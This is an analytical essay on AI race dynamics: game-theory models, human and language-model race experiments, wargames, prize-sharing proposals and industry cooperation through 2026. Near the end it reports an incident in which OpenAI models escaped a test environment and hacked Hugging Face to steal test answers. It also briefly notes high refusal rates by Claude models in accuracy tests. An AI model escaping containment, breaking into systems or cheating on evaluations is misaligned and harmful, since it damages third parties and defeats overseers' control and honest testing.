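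| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the value of a mutual race because it would raise several risks at once, including nuclear war, misuse and loss of control, and would leave less time for safety research. They also reduce the value of racing alone, because a small lead might not be enough for domination and a rival could steal or sabotage the leading system. With these changes, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

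That conclusion is weaker than it looks. With the numbers in the last column, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. So it should still race unless it is certain its rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, but that doesn't remove the problem, because this result depends only on the order.

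Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need to argue that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose we take the numbers literally and the rival would be 90% likely to race if the state raced. Holding back is then the better choice only if it would lower that probability below 60%. They think a state can influence its rival in this way, because racing persuades others that they must race too, and because deterrence and offers of cooperation can discourage them from racing. They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the state does.

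Other researchers expect competition to be harder to escape. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each side sabotages the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated encounters and the possibility of a preemptive strike makes competition more intense. Repeated encounters help Fudenberg and Koh's firms, but a state that fears sudden, decisive defeat may not expect to survive until the later rounds.

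### What if the rivals disagree about the danger?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that a disaster is no worse than defeat. Two states each choose to race for superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control, which gives both states a payoff of −C. If C is 1, this disaster is as bad as a safe win is good. In these terms, Armstrong and colleagues set C to 0.

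Racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses. How much it does so depends on σ, which measures how uncertain the technology is. With low σ, a small advantage nearly settles the contest. When the two states are equally capable, the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
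| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When C lies between the two figures in a row, both racing and pausing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on trust. A pause is possible at a lower C when the winner's advantage is smaller. More uncertainty about the technology has the same effect, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances.

If one state has a lead, it can pause while the other races. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the other state races because it has no other hope of catching up. When W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice, this happens if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

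The model understates the losses from pausing. In it, two states that both pause keep their original chances of a safe victory and lose nothing from the delay. A real moratorium could postpone the benefits of superintelligence for decades, so the true thresholds for C may be higher.

Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on the danger they perceive, and argue that this perception is growing. They cite expert warnings, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain in 2023, and polls, including one in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. This evidence shows concern, but not how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat by a rival. Signing a declaration also requires a government to give up much less than stopping AI development would.

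The model also assumes that both states have the same C, but real governments may disagree about it. Suppose two equally capable states face the conditions in the first row of the table, but A puts C at 10 and B puts it at 1. A will pause and B will race, whatever the other does. Compared with both racing, this lowers A's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%. If A could persuade B to raise its estimate of C from 1 to 2, B would pause too, and in this model the danger would disappear.

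## How do people and language models behave in race experiments?

Models of the AI race predict what companies or states would do if they consistently pursued their interests. Two experiments from 2026 tested what players do in practice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play a simple race game against a stranger online. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, which followed in August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game.

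### The race, round by round

Two players each run a company. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. The companies share a benefit of 4 in proportion to the steps they took that round, and a Safe company pays 1 for its precautions. If both choose Safe, each earns 1. If both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If the choices differ, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one earns 0.6.

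The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it averages nine rounds and nobody knows which will be the last. The company with the most steps wins a prize of 100, and tied companies get 50 each.

A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the proportion of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20% chance of a setback. Tied companies each face this risk separately. A company that loses the race faces no risk of a setback, however often it chose Unsafe, and keeps its earnings from the rounds.

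The prize is so large that a single Unsafe choice can be tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60% and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59, while one who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and can expect about 103.

### How did people play?

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on play. The prize was worth £2. Players could see both companies' previous choices, positions and risks.

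From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had planned to compare the two higher levels, expecting more caution at 90%, and found no difference. They added the 10% level after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups. People chose Unsafe about eight points more often at 10% than at the other levels, a gap only slightly larger than chance would easily explain. The groups also differed in makeup, with 69% of players at the 10% level coming from South Africa, compared with 23% at the 60% level. Nationality didn't clearly predict choices, but the comparison with the 10% level is still less secure than one planned from the start.

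Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, from a sure payment to a risky bet. Their picks didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe (95% confidence interval roughly 1.8 to 2.9). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after a rival chose Unsafe.

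The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The confidence interval runs from almost no effect to an 80% increase, and the result is not statistically significant if the analysis excludes first-round choices. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. In a simpler analysis that assumed position had the same effect in every situation, it made no clear difference.

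Both findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data. These analyses also can't show what caused what, since a player may have provoked a rival's aggression a few rounds earlier.

### How did language models differ from people?

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, compared people with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of these models chose Unsafe, with each figure based on ten races. The first row comes from an evolutionary model in which players gradually adopt whichever of four simple strategies earns the most.

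| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% | Change from 10% to 90%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% | −97.3 |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 |
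| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the OpenAI models barely responded to it. Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This suited two copies of the same model playing each other, because two companies that always choose Safe expect 59 each at any risk level, while two that always choose Unsafe expect 61.2 each at the lowest risk and 6.8 at the highest. A person paired with a stranger can't count on the other player making the same choice.

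GPT-5.4-nano's averages were close to people's, but it played differently. An algorithm that grouped similar sequences of moves found 11 common patterns, and people used all of them. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of these patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Opus 5's fell into two. The rival's last move best predicted what people, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was.

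Instructions also had a large effect on the models' behavior. When a sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that let an AI system make such decisions could therefore get cautious or reckless choices from the same system, depending on how the developer described the job.

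It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly after a round only 22% of the time. When the race was described as technology development, it never chose Unsafe at any risk level. Under other stories with identical rules, it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time. More capable models may track the race better, but Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested.

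*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a similar split across a wider range of games. Models from different companies play alike when they compete directly, but differently when they could gain by cooperating. If two governments delegated their negotiations to AI systems, the outcome might therefore depend on which suppliers they chose.

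### Do more rivals lead to more racing?

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% Unsafe | 26.8% Unsafe | 21.9% Unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% Unsafe | 87.0% Unsafe | 84.0% Unsafe |

Neither language model raced steadily more as rivals joined. But in Gan's model of AI labs, each lab races harder when there are more labs, as long as the extra labs don't change the danger from a given amount of research.

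The experiment can't test that prediction on its own, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. The benefit in each round stayed at 4 however many companies shared it, so three companies that all chose Safe earned 0.33 each per round, while five lost 0.2 each. A five-way tie paid each company only 20, which left more to gain by winning outright. These changes should have encouraged racing, yet the models didn't consistently race more. To isolate the effect of the number of companies, researchers would have to keep each company's payoffs comparable as the group grows.

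Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in last place (33% of the time) than when leading or tied for the lead (20%). Under the more risk-seeking descriptions, the leaders chose Unsafe more often. This may be because Unsafe choices had put them in the lead. The same problem makes the human results on falling behind hard to interpret.

### What can role-playing exercises add?

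Players in these races couldn't talk, make a deal or sabotage each other. Players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, have many more options. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game usually has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours.

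TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, since Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips. In a game where players can choose only Safe or Unsafe, an attempt to slow a rival's AI program could never raise the risk of war in this way.

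In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games over four years. They concluded that races were destabilizing, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' and countries' interests were hard to align.

These lessons are the impressions of the people who ran the games, so they can't establish how often real governments would race. In Paris, the moderator decided that the export ban had made war more likely, and a different moderator might have disagreed. Players also know that nobody will suffer if their country loses. The exercises are better at revealing moves and misunderstandings that a simpler model leaves out. Organizers could also test proposals by randomly giving some groups a tool, such as a reliable way to inspect rivals' data centers, and comparing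 their results with those of the other groups.

### What if a disaster hit both players?

In the laboratory race, only the winner can suffer a setback, and only because of its own choices. The main fear about advanced AI, however, is a disaster that would harm everyone, including developers that were careful or came second.

Private risk can make losing attractive. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who opens with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind, never faces a setback and has an expected payoff of 16.6, compared with 6.8 for a player who always chooses Unsafe. In a real catastrophe, staying just behind a reckless leader wouldn't protect anyone. So even if people had become much more careful at 90%, that wouldn't have shown that developers would slow down when the danger is shared.

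A new version of the experiment could use a single setback that wipes out both players' earnings, with a risk that depends on the average of their Unsafe choices. A second version could keep that shared setback and also split the prize equally, whoever won. The table shows what players would expect to earn at a maximum risk of 60% if each made the same choice in every round.

| Choices | Private risk, as in the experiments | Shared risk | Shared risk and shared prize |
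|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59, 59 | 59, 59 | 59, 59 |
| First Unsafe, second Safe | 48.6, 5.4 | 85.1, 3.8 | 50.1, 38.8 |
| Both Unsafe | 27.2, 27.2 | 27.2, 27.2 | 27.2, 27.2 |

With private risk, these payoffs form a stag hunt, because Safe is the better reply to Safe. Sharing the risk turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. A lone reckless player now creates a 30% risk for both players instead of a 60% risk for itself alone, so its expected payoff is higher. The existing experiments may therefore understate the temptation to race. But if the winner's choices alone set the risk for both players, a lone reckless player would again expect 48.6, and the game would remain a stag hunt.

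*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that the size of a shared disaster doesn't affect whether companies wait or deploy, because the same loss appears in everyone's calculation and cancels out. That makes sense if a rival would deploy anyway, but not if a company's own restraint makes the disaster less likely. Researchers could test the prediction by varying how much both players lose in a setback.

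Sharing the prize as well would make Safe the better choice whatever the rival did (59 against 50.1, or 38.8 against 27.2). But people might not respond as strongly as these figures imply. In the July experiment, they chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, even though the higher risk cut the expected payoff for two players who always chose Unsafe to a quarter of what it was at 60%.

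## How can rivals be given a stake in each other's success?

In the race between two labs, the winner took the whole prize. Both labs therefore cut corners, which gave each an expected payoff of 37.5, compared with 47.5 if both had been careful. Suppose the labs agree beforehand that the winner will give the other a share s of the prize.

### How large a share would stop the race?

If both labs are careful, each is as likely to pay as to receive, so each still expects 47.5. A lab that cuts corners alone wins 70% of the time and keeps 1 − s of the prize. The other 30% of the time it loses and receives s. With a 15% risk of disaster, it expects

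0.85 × [0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s] × 100 = 0.85 × (0.7 − 0.4s) × 100

This equals 59.5 − 34s, which falls below 47.5 when s is above about 35%. A lab then does better by being careful if its rival is careful. Against a rival that cuts corners, a careful lab expects 25.5 + 34s, which rises above 37.5 at the same 35%. The thresholds match because each lab that cuts corners adds the same ten points to the risk. With any larger share, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

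In the stag hunt, where cutting corners was more dangerous, a share of about 31% is enough that the labs no longer need to trust each other to be cautious. Without it, each lab had to be more than 80% sure that the other would be.

Both labs have to promise to share, and they do need to trust each other to keep that promise. If only Lab A promised, it would have to offer more than about 55% before Lab B preferred to be careful. A could then expect at most 27, which is worse than the 37.5 it can expect from the race.

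A lab with a clear lead may also refuse a sharing deal. Suppose one lab wins 80% of the time when both behave alike. Its expected payoff is 60 if both cut corners and nobody shares, so it would turn down any mutual share above about 28%, even if the deal made both labs careful.

The calculation leaves out what happens after somebody wins. The winner then holds the whole prize and has a reason to keep it, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. The calculation also leaves out how sharing affects research. Suppose both labs are careful and one could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by working harder. Without sharing, that effort is worth 9.5 to the lab. With a 36% share it is worth 2.7, and with an equal split it is worth nothing. Some of the lost effort would have produced better medicines or safer systems. A third lab outside the deal would keep its full incentive and might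 overtake them both.

### What makes cooperation easier?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three researchers then at OpenAI, gives a more general way to judge such schemes. A company should develop AI responsibly if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where p is the probability it gives to its rival doing the same. The other letters are its payoffs when both are responsible (a), when it alone is (b), when only the rival is (c) and when neither is (d). Each of the five quantities corresponds to a factor that makes cooperation easier.

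| Factor | What helps | Payoff in the first race | Payoff with a 40% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher p | | |
| Shared upside | A higher a | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Low exposure | A higher b | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| Low advantage | A lower c | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| Shared downside | A lower d | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Sharing the prize means that a lab loses less by being the only careful one and gains less by being the only careless one. It doesn't change the payoffs when all labs are careful or all are careless.

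A company also has more reason to trust a rival that would gain little by cheating. Trust can grow or collapse in cycles, as each company responds to signs of trust or distrust from the other. A company might also break an agreement by accident, for instance by underestimating how much safety work it needs, so vague terms are a problem even among companies that want to comply.

Enforcement matters too. The paper compares two American schemes in which an industry regulates itself. The nuclear operators' scheme is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

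Five proposals would give AI developers or states some stake in a rival's success.

| Proposal | Who is bound | What triggers it | Who could enforce it | Factors it could improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to assist a rival | OpenAI | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI | Possibly two state attorneys general | Low exposure, trust |
| Windfall clause | Any company that signs | Profits pass a very high threshold | Courts | Low exposure, if the loser's side gets some of the money |
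| Cross-ownership | Companies that rivals partly own | Nothing, since the stake exists from the start | Courts | Low exposure, low advantage |
| Joint project | Its members | Nothing, since members own it from the start | Courts for companies, other members for states | Trust, low exposure, low advantage |
| Access in return for limits | The supplier and the states that accept | A state follows the rules | The supplier, by cutting off access | Shared upside, low advantage |

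### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says it is concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would be decided case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

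Such a promise could let a careful leader slow down without fear that OpenAI would overtake it. It also rewards caution, because OpenAI owes nothing to a reckless project. And the promise binds OpenAI only when it is behind, so it wouldn't have a decisive lead that let it break its word with impunity. But the leader promises nothing in return. OpenAI's nonprofit might accept that, because the Charter treats the company's mission as fulfilled if its work helps others build beneficial AGI, though the company's investors have less reason to.

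Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he led Anthropic, made the clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to Tech Brew, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto a merger under the clause. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a passage in which Amodei recalls that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". In that account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. OpenAI could still have lent a rival staff or computing power, but Microsoft could block a merger, the fullest kind of help.

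The clause survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. An agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new for-profit company to publish the Charter as a description of its principles, and provides for disputes to be heard in a San Francisco court. Delaware's condition is a little stronger. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists a commitment to use those principles in carrying out the mission. Critics at Not For Private Gain welcomed this as an important concession in their *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). But they pointed out that the promise to assist a rival isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

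A rival that OpenAI refused to help isn't a party to either agreement. The attorneys general might take up its case, but they would have to show that the rival met the conditions, and OpenAI makes the first judgment about which developers are safety-conscious. Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, reports Altman's doubts in November 2026 about Anthropic, an obvious candidate. If he isn't sure that Anthropic qualifies, it is hard to think of a competitor that would.

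The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but by then the company had published newer principles that don't repeat the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. That may be a more realistic commitment than standing aside, and OpenAI could keep it without deciding who is winning. But it gives a rival much less to rely on, because Altman doesn't say when such a period would begin or what OpenAI would do.

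### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in a 2020 report from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The threshold might be annual profits equal to 1% of the world's economic output, which would now be more than $1 trillion. Such a promise should be fairly easy to make, since the company pays nothing unless it becomes more profitable than any company has ever been.

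The money is meant for humanity in general, not for the losing lab, which limits how much the clause can affect a race. If the winner in the example gave half the prize to the public, every payoff would halve. A lab that cut corners alone would expect 29.75, compared with 23.75 if both labs took care, and both would still cut corners. The clause changes their choice only if they care about what the public receives.

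It could do more between states, because the loser's citizens would be among the recipients. If an American company divided half the prize equally among the world's people, China, with about 17% of the world's population, would receive roughly 9% of the whole prize. The Chinese government would then have something to lose if the American project ended in disaster. But 9% is far below the 35% that two equal rivals need in the example.

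No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause, but OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and gave its nonprofit the right to everything above the cap. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap while the company was still losing money. Not For Private Gain reports that the nonprofit instead holds 26% of the equity, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group worries that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed, although its safety committee can halt a release.

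A company that rewrites such a promise before it has cost anything may be even less willing to honor one that costs trillions. Supporters can reply that outside enforcement made a difference even here. Early in 2025, reports put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, and it had grown to 26% by the time two attorneys general finished their reviews. Without the details of the old cap, outsiders can't tell whether the public gained or lost overall. This company also needed the officials' consent to restructure, whereas one with a decisive lead might need nothing from them.

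### What if rivals owned part of each other?

Rivals can gain a stake in each other's success before anyone wins by exchanging shares. If the owners of each lab swapped 36% of their shares for shares in the other, their payoffs would be the same as if the labs had promised to share 36% of the prize. The winner wouldn't have to make a special payment, and courts already protect shareholders. If the labs themselves held the shares, each would need about 55% of the other, because some of the money paid to the loser would flow back to the winner as a part-owner. Each company would then control the other, which would be close to a merger.

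Today's large stakes are one-way. Microsoft, which also trains its own models, held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until somebody verified that AGI existed, whichever came first, and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google also owns part of Anthropic. In the example, a one-way stake of 27% makes neither lab careful. The lab that holds it would need more than 55% to be careful, and the lab that sold it still has the same reasons to cut corners.

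Partners can also agree to change their terms. Under an older clause, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) found that the clause appeared to end in April 2026. Two labs that regretted a share swap could likewise agree to undo it, unless a regulator or another outsider also had to approve.

Companies that own much of each other have less reason to compete for customers, so antitrust authorities may object. The labs could reduce this problem by holding shares that carry no votes and no access to each other's plans. But then each lab's managers might keep trying to win, whatever their owners would prefer. Governments also restrict foreign ownership of sensitive technology, which makes shared ownership more practical for two American companies than for an American and a Chinese one. Even between American companies, the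 shares would protect the loser only while the winner still obeyed the courts.

### Could rivals build one system together?

In a joint project, rivals share ownership instead of competing. The two nations in Critch's example had to agree on how much weight a shared system would give each of them. Real partners would also have to settle who pays, who hosts the data centers and who may use the results. In return, they would benefit as the work progressed, and their staff would see how carefully the others worked.

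A country with a technical lead may accept such an arrangement. When the satellite organization Intelsat began in 1964, the United States was well ahead of the other members and held a share of about 61%. Members' shares came to depend on how much they used the system, so the American share fell as others used it more. But the Soviet Union stayed out and later set up a competing system, Intersputnik. A joint AI project that attracted America's allies but not China would also leave out a major rival. No project yet unites the leading American and Chinese developers.

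The government hosting all of a joint project's computers might also seize them once the system became powerful enough to give that country a decisive lead. The members could spread the computers among several countries, or design them so that the model runs only when more than one government supplies a key. These precautions would work only if nobody could copy the model and run it elsewhere.

A single project would also leave no competitor to check it. Katzke and Futerman feared that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions, and a multinational project would still have a few people in charge. Its defenders can answer that the partners would at least watch one another, while the winner of a race would need nobody's permission. That answer depends on each partner having its own inspectors and the power to stop the work.

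### What could states get for accepting limits?

A state that doesn't expect to win a race might accept limits in return for use of the winner's technology. Altman made an offer of this kind in the *Financial Times* in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), a US-led forum would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

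Axios' *Behind the Curtain* likens Altman's plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to leading models and markets as the reward for compliance. Amodei had proposed a federal agency that could block releases, and Hassabis an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Both also want their plans to extend to other countries, but Altman's depends most on what those countries would get in return.

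Altman and other executives had already discussed common standards with G7 leaders in June. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said afterwards that standards could help countries secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". He spoke of democratic countries working together, which seems to exclude China. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presented American rules as groundwork for a US-led global framework. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and could enforce them.

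Offers like this can be smallest for countries that are far behind. Suppose a state can stop racing in return for 10% of the prize from a careful winner. If the winner runs a 5% risk of disaster, the offer is worth 9.5% of the prize on average. If the alternative is a race with a 25% risk of disaster, a state should accept when its chance of winning is below about 13%. A state with an even chance would want about 40% of the prize. Most countries would therefore accept a modest share, but the few that could win, whose restraint matters most, would ask for much more.

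A club of weaker countries could still put pressure on a strong one. Some of them are essential to the chip supply chain, and together they are a large market. In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of states and companies, which they expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Unlike developers that stayed outside, member companies could charge governments higher prices for certified systems, keep their access to lucrative markets and use public money to meet the standards.

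The kind of access also matters. A supplier that runs a model in its own data centers can cut a country off at any time, and so can the supplier's government. Axios reports that the US government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to leading models. Chips are harder to take back after delivery, but the country that receives them could use them to race. A share of profits helps the recipient race less directly, but it lasts only as long as the winner keeps paying.

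Suppliers could deliver chips in small batches, with an inspection before each, so that neither side would lose much if the other cheated. This would suit steady AI progress, but if a breakthrough gave the supplier a decisive lead between two batches, the recipient would have only the chips that had already arrived.

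## How far have AI companies and governments cooperated?

Most schemes for sharing the gains from AI exist only on paper. By early December 2026, companies and governments had taken more modest steps. They had exchanged information, made promises that depended on what others did, sometimes held back unilaterally, and begun to discuss reciprocal limits that an outsider could check. Such steps are better evidence of cooperation when they require a sacrifice, when rivals respond in kind, and when a third party can confirm them.

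### What did the companies share in 2025?

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, after each relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other. Both published their results in August. In Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

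Each company made a small but real concession by letting a competitor publish unflattering results about its products, and did so because the other did the same. But the models were already on sale, so neither company learned much about what the other was building. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) reports that Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

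The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, offers a more regular channel. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members gain from this even as they compete fiercely, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats another's. Outsiders cannot verify that members share the most important information.

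### What did the Hugging Face incident change?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model.

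On 28 July, soon after the disclosure, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, although press reports at the time gave more than 1,200. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and senior staff at Google.

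The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. According to the statement, companies might need help because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the site that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

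Signing was easy and bound no company. It may still have been useful, because rivals in a stag hunt need to know that the others would join them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A chief scientist's signature gives rivals some evidence of what the company wants, though the scientist may not have the final say on how fast it develops AI.

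### Which promises did rivals match in September?

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

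The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take on its own.

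Rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that pacing was needed, and that evening Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Only Altman matched a specific commitment. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that OpenAI promised evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic, whose version includes desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

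Altman also accepted some cost. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because he thought it could do its safety work better as a private company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he expected the shift towards safety to be expensive but worthwhile, because it would maintain confidence in American AI companies.

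By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Close access allowed METR, an outside evaluator, to report in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them.

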